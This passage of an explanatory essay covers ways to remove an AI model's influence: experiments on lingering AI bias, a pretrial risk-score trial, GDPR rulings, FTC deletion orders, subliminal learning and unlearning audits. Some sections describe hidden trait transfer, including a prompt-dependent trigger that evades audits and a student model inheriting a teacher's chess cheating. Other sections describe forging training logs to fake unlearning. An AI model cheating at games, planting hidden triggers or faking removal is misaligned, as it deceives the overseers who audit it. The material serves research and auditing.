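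Salvi and colleagues also tested debriefing. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the group that had used an ordinary search engine. Most people therefore did not change their choice. This is a weak test of debriefing, however, because participants could give up the book but not pick a different one.

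*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which a warning did reduce a model's influence. ChatGPT tried over three rounds of conversation to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it persuaded them less when they had been led to believe it was politically biased. One possible reason is that these participants knew they were in an argument, whereas an autocomplete suggestion appears as a continuation of the user's own sentence. However, the chatbot had instructions to defend the consensus among academic economists and not to make up evidence, so the warning weakened advice that was probably sound.

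### Errors that remain after the assistant is gone

Taking the model away seems a more thorough remedy. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested it in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* by asking people to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI assistant labelled every image and was usually right, but it always mislabelled images with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants completed a first phase with the assistant and then continued without it, while a comparison group did the task unaided.

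Vicente and Matute repeated the task and added warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). In the last of their three experiments, 81 people used the assistant after reading that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, 84 used it without this warning, and 78 never had an assistant. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the kind of image that the assistant mislabelled.

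| Experiment | With the assistant | After its withdrawal | People not yet or never assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment (199 people) | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment (197 people) | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

In the second experiment of 2023, the gap between assisted and unassisted people fell from 29 points to 13 after the assistant was removed, so nearly half of its influence remained. In the third experiment, the gap fell only from 30 points to 26. About 81% of the participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the advice, but many of them evidently repeated those mistakes anyway. Practising without the assistant first did not protect people either, since the comparison group in that experiment made 7% errors when working alone and 37% when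 it then received the assistant.

The assistant's influence also spread to cases where it had given no advice. Some images in the later phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the assistant classified 58% of these images in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for the unassisted group. An organisation that reviewed only the cases where its model gave bad advice would miss effects like this.

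Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations for the persistence. People may need time to return to careful inspection after relying on labels, in which case the errors should fade with practice. Or they may have learned a wrong rule from the assistant, and the errors could last much longer. The experiments took minutes and used volunteers rather than doctors, so they don't show how long the effect would last in a hospital. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect across a range of tasks, with people who repeatedly use biased AI systems becoming more biased themselves.

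The warning in the 2026 experiments is the most promising remedy for errors that persist. In the second experiment, with 198 people, those who had read the warning made errors on about 14% of the relevant images after the assistant was withdrawn, compared with 28% for those who had not. Wording also mattered in the first experiment, with 175 students. During the assisted phase, students given no information had an error rate of 29%, compared with 13% for those told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. Those told that 80% were correct, which is the same fact, had an error rate of 20%, which was not a significant improvement over no information.

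Vicente and Matute treat the warned group in the third experiment as having largely escaped the bias, because after the assistant was withdrawn, the group's error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who never had one. An equivalence test is meant to prevent this inference. The difference was 9 points, and the reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 4.3, so the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 16 points. The warned group would pass an equivalence test only with a tolerance of about 16 points, and the unassisted group's error rate was only 6%. The difference would have been significant without the correction for the large number of comparisons in the analysis. These data are good evidence that a warning can reduce the residual influence, but they do not show that a warning removes it.

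### A randomised trial of pretrial risk scores

The tissue task has a known right answer, so mistakes reveal the assistant's influence. Most important decisions have no such answer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies one of these in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court hearing, a judge must decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information and recommends one of the two options.

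Every case has two possible decisions, D(1) if the judge sees the recommendation and D(0) if not. The recommendation's influence on that case is D(1) − D(0), but only one of the two decisions happens. If asked, a judge who has seen the recommendation can only guess what they would have decided without it. The participants who denied that a writing assistant had influenced them were making the same kind of guess, and language models' accounts of their own decisions are no more reliable.

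The trial provided the recommendation to the judge in a random subset of cases. Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike on average in everything else, including the seriousness of the charges and the judge's own leanings. It follows that

average influence = average decision with the recommendation − average decision without it

This holds whether or not the judge notices the influence. The researchers could also compute the recommendation for cases where the judge did not see it, which allows a closer comparison. The percentages below come from the published counts.

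| | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Decisions that agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendation pushed decisions in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled out. But agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 90% interval about 2.3 to 8.9). This result would support a claim that the influence was below 10 points, but not a claim that it was below 2. The 5.6 points are also a minimum estimate of the share of decisions that changed, because any judge who reacted against the recommendation would have lowered the figure.

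The recommendation influenced the judge's decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of those decisions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) similarly concludes that such aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A modest effect may still exceed the tolerance when the decision is whether somebody has to pay to leave jail.

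The design measures an average effect, so it cannot show whether the recommendation changed the outcome of a particular defendant's hearing. It also assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. If judges pick up the formula's patterns, as the volunteers did with the tissue images, the formula also influences the cases without a recommendation, and the trial underestimates its total effect. Randomly assigning whole courts or judges to receive recommendations or not would avoid this problem, but would require many more of them.

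### The legal test in the SCHUFA ruling

How far a person's decision depends on a score also matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

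The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Case C-634/21* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The law then prohibits the practice unless an exception applies. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could call its score mere preparation and the lender could not explain the score, since it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

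The court did not define "strongly" with a number. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the outcome therefore rests on a finding of fact. A credit agency could try to avoid the ruling by showing that its own clients behave differently.

The rate of agreement between scores and decisions is a poor measure of a model's influence. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where it was visible and 69.9% of cases where it was not. Most of the agreement arose because the judge and the formula responded to similar facts. A loan officer who reads an applicant's full financial history might likewise refuse nearly everyone with a low score without looking at the score. Frequent disagreement doesn't rule out influence either, since an officer who often overrides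 the score may still rely on it in the remaining cases.

Austrian courts have applied the test to a system that sorts jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, which affects the support they can receive. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and a lower court lifted the ban. Austria's highest administrative court overturned that decision in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), and the case went back for a new hearing. The same court has since restated the test as whether the score decisively guides ("maßgeblich geleitet") what the other party does (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

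At the new hearing in September 2025, the lower court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court was persuaded because advisers interviewed every jobseeker, had training and guidelines that told them to form their own view, and could correct the system's result, and because the service monitored how often they corrected it. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations, but the court saw "no indications" that these advisers used the score as the decisive factor. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

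Training and guidelines show that advisers were free to depart from the score, which is relevant to the legal question of who holds authority, but they are weak evidence about whether the score influenced them. The warnings in the writing experiments also told people to think for themselves, and their opinions shifted anyway. Data on corrections would be more informative, but only alongside data on what advisers conclude when they can't see the score. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* describes an energy company that rejected a customer within minutes. That speed suggests that no person considered the application, but a slower refusal would not show that somebody had considered it independently.

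The best evidence would come from copying the Dane County trial. A lender could withhold the score from its staff in a random share of applications and measure how much the score changes their decisions. If the results varied about as much as those in Dane County, the lender would need roughly 16,000 applications to rule out a change of more than 2 points in agreement, with an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero. A large bank could manage this. The credit agency could not do it alone because it does not control the lenders' decisions, although the ruling makes it responsible for a score that they draw on strongly.

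A lender could also satisfy the legal test without neutralising the score. If the score changed one decision in ten, the lender might not count as drawing strongly on it, but the score would still have altered the outcome for many applicants.

### Asking the same person or a fresh one

Under the GDPR, a person who contests an automated decision has a right to human intervention if the decision was allowed because a contract required it or the person consented. The provision does not say that the human reviewer must be unaware of the model's score, so the review could be done by someone who has seen the score or by someone who has not.

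One option is to ask the original decision-maker to disregard the advice and decide again. This is an offset, because the advice remains in the person's memory and they have to estimate how much it affected them and correct for that amount. People who don't believe they were influenced have no reason to correct, and others may correct too much. None of the experiments above gave participants exactly this instruction for the same case, but the results of debriefing and withdrawal are discouraging.

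The other form is to give the case to somebody who has never seen the advice. This is removal, and the unassisted groups in the tissue experiments indicate what it can achieve. On the images that the assistant had mislabelled, people who had never used it were wrong 5–7% of the time, while people who had lost their assistant were wrong 15–33% of the time. Those later images were new to both groups. Someone who returns to a case they have already decided may do even worse if they are reluctant to contradict themselves.

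A fresh decision removes the model's influence only if the new reviewer sees nothing shaped by it. Hiding the score removes its direct influence, but the file may also contain the first decision, notes that echo the advice, or documents requested because the score was low, all of which are part of the score's total influence. The reviewer should also not have used the same model on earlier cases, since the tissue experiments found that people carry a model's errors over to new cases. This may be the hardest condition to meet in an office where everyone has used the system for years.

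An organisation can make later review easier by recording people's views before they see any advice. In one group of the trial in *Borrowed or kept?*, the software hid the AI panel until the participant had submitted a written position and an outline of three to five points. Reviewers can compare later decisions with a record like this because it comes from the same person, on the same case, before the advice could affect it. The comparison is imperfect because someone who has used the model before may already have learned from it.

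Fresh reviewers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. If a second loan officer approves an application that the first one refused, the score may have caused the refusal, or the second officer may be more lenient. The new decision can replace the old one even if nobody knows which explanation is right. To measure the model's influence on a set of past cases, an organisation would need to give the same files to two randomly chosen groups of fresh reviewers, one with the model's advice and one without, and compare their decisions.

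## Deleting a model and the models trained on its output

Although people can't unsee a model's advice, a company can delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz, the first such settlement, with Cambridge Analytica in 2019, covered "algorithms or equations" that came wholly or partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

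### The FTC's deletion orders

Three later orders define the remedy more precisely. Everalbum developed face recognition using photos and videos that people uploaded to its Ever app. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a children's weight-management programme called Kurbo and, according to the FTC, broke a children's privacy law. The FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using face recognition in its shops without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The terms below come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* for Everalbum and its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) for Rite Aid. The WW terms come from two law firms' accounts of the settlement, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) and another firm's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*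 (2022).

| Company | Data to delete | Models to delete | Deadline for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts; numerical descriptions of faces made without consent | Those developed "in whole or in part" using Ever users' biometric information | 90 days |
| WW (2022) | Personal information collected from children | Those developed "in whole or in part" using children's information from Kurbo | 90 days |
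| Rite Aid (sued 2023, order 2024) | Photos and videos used or collected for face recognition | Those derived "in whole or in part" from the photos and videos | 45 days |

In each case the proof of deletion was a written statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC said it would make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The FTC could demand Everalbum's records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer, but neither the Everalbum nor the Rite Aid deletion provisions required an outside expert to search the company's systems or test its remaining models. Lying in a sworn statement is risky, but the signer can vouch only for the copies the company knows about.

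The Rite Aid order also covered copies outside the company. Rite Aid had 60 days to identify every third party, except government bodies, that had received the photos or anything derived from them. It had to tell each one to delete the material, demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* describes another order that required the data broker X-Mode to delete location data and products made from it unless an exception applied.

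The remedy may now be falling out of favour. In March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid, a dating site that had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the data, and told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

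### What deletion leaves behind

Deletion is the clearest form of removal. Once every copy of a model is gone, it can't directly influence another decision, so nobody has to set a tolerance, search for triggers or even know what the model had learned. Unlearning, which tries to remove only certain data or features from a trained model, doesn't provide the same certainty.

But a model's total influence includes what it passed on while it existed. People may keep repeating its errors, and its outputs may have become training data for other models. Developers often do this deliberately through distillation, in which they train a small, cheap model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher).

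The FTC's definitions differ in how clearly they cover a student model, which is one trained on another model's outputs. WW had to delete models developed using children's information, and a student trained only on another model's outputs arguably never used any. Rite Aid had to delete both data and models derived from the photos, which more plausibly includes the original model's outputs and a student trained on them. Even under the wider definition, someone has to know that the student exists before it can be deleted.

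### The subliminal learning experiments

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through training data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with publicly available models. They gave a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, telling it that it loved a certain animal. The teacher then produced 30,000 answers, each continuing a sequence of random numbers with up to ten more. The researchers discarded answers that were not correctly formatted lists of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a student on these, starting from the same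 model as the teacher but without the instruction about the animal. A control student was trained the same way on numbers from a model that had never received the instruction. The researchers then asked both students neutral questions about their favourite animal.

The replication confirmed the effect, which was even larger for politicians, a category the researchers had added. After training on numbers from a teacher whose prompt favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The numbers looked ordinary. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

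Skills and conditional behaviours can pass to a student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, after filtering out anything about counting letters or spelling. Training a student on the answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%.

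Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student was trained only on number sequences, yet answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the finished text.

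### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed from teacher to student when both started from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A theorem from the original work helps explain this. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

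A simplified case shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix describing how each output number responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J d. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ = η Jᵀ J d

where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this change by d shows whether the two point the same way:

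d · Δ = η ‖J d‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ, whether the input concerns owls or numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, so the product can have either sign. The argument is not specific to language models, and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the original experiments also included a toy network.

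The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas real training takes many. Moving towards the teacher also does not guarantee that a particular trait will appear. Nor does the theorem directly cover a teacher that has only received a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the untrained student. For this case, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under idealised conditions, the prompt that generated the data predicts those data better than any other prompt. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the prompt, even though a human reader sees only numbers.

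### Limits and countermeasures

The effect is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the Ministral model, and some Qwen students named an animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This narrows the risk, but LoRA is common, and *Beyond Owls* also used it to train its student models.

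Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The training prompt had become a trigger for the trait, so an auditor who tested only under the default prompt would have found no sign of it.

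The most consistent countermeasure so far is what Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) call liminal training in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. It penalises the student for departing from the base model's predictions early in training, then gradually relaxes the penalty. Across five models, ordinary training on a biased teacher's numbers raised the average probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points. With liminal training the rise was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.3), which would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of half a point.

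When the training data were worked solutions to mathematics problems, the average rise fell from 3.32 to 0.85 points. The students still learned the mathematics, gaining an average of 22.2 points in accuracy, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training. More of the rise remained in Gemma, the model that had acquired the most, where it fell from 13.32 to 4.14 points. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data often failed to stop the transfer. Freezing parts of the network only reduced it, and the more the researchers froze, the less mathematics the student learned.

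Developers can also intervene while the teacher generates data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer of a trait to a single direction in the model's activations and reports that ablating this direction in the teacher prevents the transfer. Ablation requires the developer to know about the trait and to control the teacher, so it cannot help with data that a deleted model has already produced.

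### Evidence that a student is free of its teacher

Reading or filtering the data is weak evidence, because all of these transfers took place through filtered data. Hu and colleagues developed a more sensitive method, which replaces the system prompt with a string of adjustable numbers and tunes them until the base model predicts the suspect data as well as possible. It then has the model put this string into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number data from teachers with four different favourite animals, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven common methods that search for a prompt in other ways never did.

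These runs are positive controls, and they suggest that the method has about a 0.9 chance of detecting a planted animal preference. If false alarms are rare, a clean result would cut the odds of such a preference to roughly a tenth of what they were before the test. It would be much weaker evidence about other kinds of trait, or about a teacher that acquired its trait through training. The method also sometimes recovered a trait from data that had not passed it to the student, so a positive result can show that a student was exposed to a trait but not that the student acquired it.

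A student with a different base model is less likely to inherit a hidden trait, but it still can. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between unrelated models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. They also found cross-model effects when a biased model only selected examples from an existing collection. A different base also does not stop the student from learning what the data openly contain, such as a teacher's censored answers.

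The most direct evidence comes from a comparison student, which the developer trains from the same base, on the same prompts and with the same settings, but with answers from a neutral teacher. The comparison student supplies the reference decision, and the difference between the two students estimates the influence of the teacher's trait. In the letter-counting experiment, this difference was 17.5 percentage points. Comparing the student with its own earlier state would be less reliable, because Yanagisawa and colleagues found that preferences can shift even after training on neutral data.

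Comparing one pair of students is not enough. Nief and colleagues found that generating a new dataset from the same teacher changed the result much more than retraining on the old one. In the study by van der Weijden and colleagues, the five students for each trait shared a single dataset, so the confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty. A convincing comparison would use several datasets from each teacher and test the students under the system prompts used in both training and deployment. The neutral teacher must also be free of the trait. If both teachers descend from the deleted model, both groups of students may have the trait and show no difference.

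A comparison student also reveals only the traits that somebody thinks to test. Egan and colleagues propose a way to search for an unknown trait in the weights. They train several students from one base, each on a different task but with data from the same teacher. The skills a student needs vary from task to task, whereas the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

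S⁻¹ m

where m is the average change in weights and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. Directions that vary a lot therefore count for less. When Egan and colleagues exaggerated the change along the estimated direction, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. However, the formula always returns some direction, and they state that it does not certify that the direction is a trait. It can also miss a trait that is transferred unevenly between tasks.

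This search needs several datasets from the teacher, and a comparison is easier to design when someone can still examine the teacher's behaviour. Deleting the teacher first therefore destroys evidence about its students. A regulator could ask for a copy to be kept until the tests are finished. The Everalbum order would have allowed this, because it let the company retain material at a government agency's request.

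These tests are unnecessary for a model that never learned from the teacher's outputs, directly or through other models. To show that a model meets this condition, a developer needs a lineage record, which lists each model's base, its training data and any models that generated those data. Unlike a behavioural test, a complete record would also rule out inherited traits that nobody has thought to look for. It would have to cover more than one generation, since *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats it as an open question whether traits survive repeated distillation. A complete record is hard to compile when training data come from the web, where text written by models is often unlabelled.

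Rite Aid's list of third parties is only a partial lineage record, because the company did not have to trace what the recipients had built. Clarifai said it had not shared the OkCupid data with third parties, but that statement does not cover the outputs of its face-recognition models. Customers could have been using those outputs, and training other models on them, for up to twelve years.

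## Removing a record or a feature from a trained model

Deleting a model also destroys everything useful it had learned, so a developer who has to remove only part of the data will usually prefer unlearning. The criterion for success depends on whether the developer is removing a record or a feature.

A record is one item of training data, such as a single customer's loan history. Its removal succeeds if the model behaves as though it had been trained without the record. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as customers' location. Its removal succeeds if changing the feature does not change the prediction by any route. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is enough to remove a record, but it often fails to remove a feature, because the feature can still influence predictions through other inputs.

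### The retrained model as a reference

The reference for a record is the model that the same training process would have produced from the remaining data. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two retrained models will differ slightly from each other. The definition of successful unlearning therefore compares probabilities. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a standard version, which requires for any set S of possible models that

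P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models exchanged. Together, ε and δ act as the tolerance. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no test result can be more than about 11% likelier for one model than for the other. At an ε of 5, a result can be almost 150 times likelier. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical proof that they meet such a bound. Others, such as simply training for longer on the remaining data, have no guarantee.

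Auditors can test these methods with membership inference, which tries to tell whether an example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The auditor records how confident models are about an example when they have trained on it and when they have not, then checks which pattern the model under test fits better.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an audit on this idea. In each run, they added a random half of the candidate data to the training set, trained a model and applied the unlearning method to that half. They then used the unlearned model to guess which candidate data had been added. After perfect unlearning, about half of the guesses would be right. If more are right, the excess gives a lower bound on ε, with at most a 5% chance that the bound is too high.

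One experiment drew its candidates from 4,500 images in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures. After further training on the remaining images, the model correctly classified about 59% of the forgotten images and about 53% of images it had never seen. Despite these similar accuracies, the audit put ε at 81.5 or more. The bound covers all the forgotten images together, so it can be this large even if no single image is easy to identify. A method with a proof did even worse, with a bound of 142.5. Its proof assumes that the training error is convex (bowl-shaped), which is not true of neural networks.

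Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks passed the audit. This is only weak evidence of unlearning, which the audit can refute but not establish. For one of the methods, the bound stayed near zero even at an ε of 100,000, a guarantee so loose that it permits practically any difference. The researchers had divided the data for this method into only six batches, and by their formula even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.

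This test also takes dozens of rounds of training and unlearning, which is impractical for a large language model. It evaluates the unlearning method in general, so it does not show that a developer applied the method to the model in use.

### Why the final weights are not proof

Inspecting the model's weights might seem to settle whether the developer did so. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that it cannot. At each step of training, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates for each one how the weights should change to reduce the error. This calculation gives the gradient, and the step uses its average:

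new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the batch

where η sets the size of the step. Because only the average matters, a different batch can produce almost the same step. If σ² is the variance of the gradient across single examples, the chance that a batch of b examples has an average more than t away from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bt²). Large batches therefore tend to produce similar steps.

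A developer who wants to avoid unlearning can use this to forge a training log. For every batch that contained the record, the developer searches the remaining data for a batch that gives nearly the same step, and logs that batch instead. The log then lists only batches without the record, yet it leads to the weights the developer already has. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute steps ended within a distance of about 0.000001 of the recorded weights.

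Training with the record and training without it can produce the same weights, so no one can tell from the weights, or from a log of how they developed, whether the record was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, which outsiders must be able to audit.

Later work disputes how easily a forger would succeed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, find that a verifier can easily detect existing attacks because they do not match the gradients closely enough. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that, under mild assumptions, extremely few of the possible data points are suitable substitutes. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer followed the unlearning procedure, with defences against two known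 forging methods.

These replies make forged logs less of a threat, but they rely on a verifier who can check the training process, so the final weights alone are still not enough. An auditor could also require the developer to fix the batch order in advance, for instance with a published random seed, so that the developer could not choose substitutes.

### Relearning tests on language models

A fact that a language model knows usually appears in many training documents, so removing one record may not remove the fact. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model knows something. Researchers therefore use relearning tests, in which they retrain the model briefly and check whether the missing knowledge returns.

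If the tester retrains the model on the same facts, the model may learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Any tested fact the model recovered must still have been in the weights. For all three unlearning methods they tried, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining.

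Even a perfect match in behaviour does not guarantee removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models that had learned Korean or multiplication to imitate models that had not. The imitation was nearly perfect, so a black-box test would have found almost no difference. But when the researchers then taught the missing skill to both, the imitators learned it much faster.

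Knowledge that reappears only after further training is not affecting the model's current decisions, so relearning tests check a stronger claim than many users need. That claim matters when somebody may train the model further, as anyone can if its weights are public.

Models trained without the unwanted data provide a standard for comparison. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, so removing knowledge from the weights does not stop it from influencing a decision through the input.

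Some recent unlearning methods have held up well against retraining. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute earlier failures to damage that spreads beyond the target. Making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Retraining on other facts repairs what they share with the target, which restores the target too. CIR filters out activation patterns common to many texts before changing the weights, so it alters mainly what is specific to the target.

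In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a second filter, MCU, with a similar purpose. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on the model Llama-3.1-8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. The table compares MCU's results with those of RMU, an older method that scrambles the model's activations on such topics. Guessing would give 25% on the hazardous topics.

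| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned / retrained | Biology: unlearned / retrained | General knowledge after cybersecurity unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% / 54.6% | 26.7% / 49.8% | 52.8% |
| CIR | 20.2% / 37.2% | 22.1% / 29.7% | 65.0% |
| CIR and MCU | 25.9% / 31.6% | 22.8% / 26.4% | 64.7% |

With both filters, accuracy after retraining stayed within 7 points of guessing, and general knowledge barely declined. Xiao and colleagues tested only retraining and note that other attacks, such as prompts designed to get around safeguards, may need additional defences.

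Lee and colleagues achieved robust unlearning in another way, by training a randomly initialised model to imitate an unlearned one. In some cases, the new model relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. This is consistent with the finding that hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base. A variant that needs less computation starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. In small experiments, it was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation, but on Gemma 2, an existing model, it had no clear advantage over other methods.

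How well a model appears to resist relearning depends on the data the tester retrains it on. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can withstand retraining on the data it was meant to keep, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the tester adds forgotten examples. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on harmless sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones, but about different people or things, brought answers back, while text about the same people in another format did not. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored best at forgetting in one comparison, but its forgetting still weakened when its developers retrained the model on the forgotten data.

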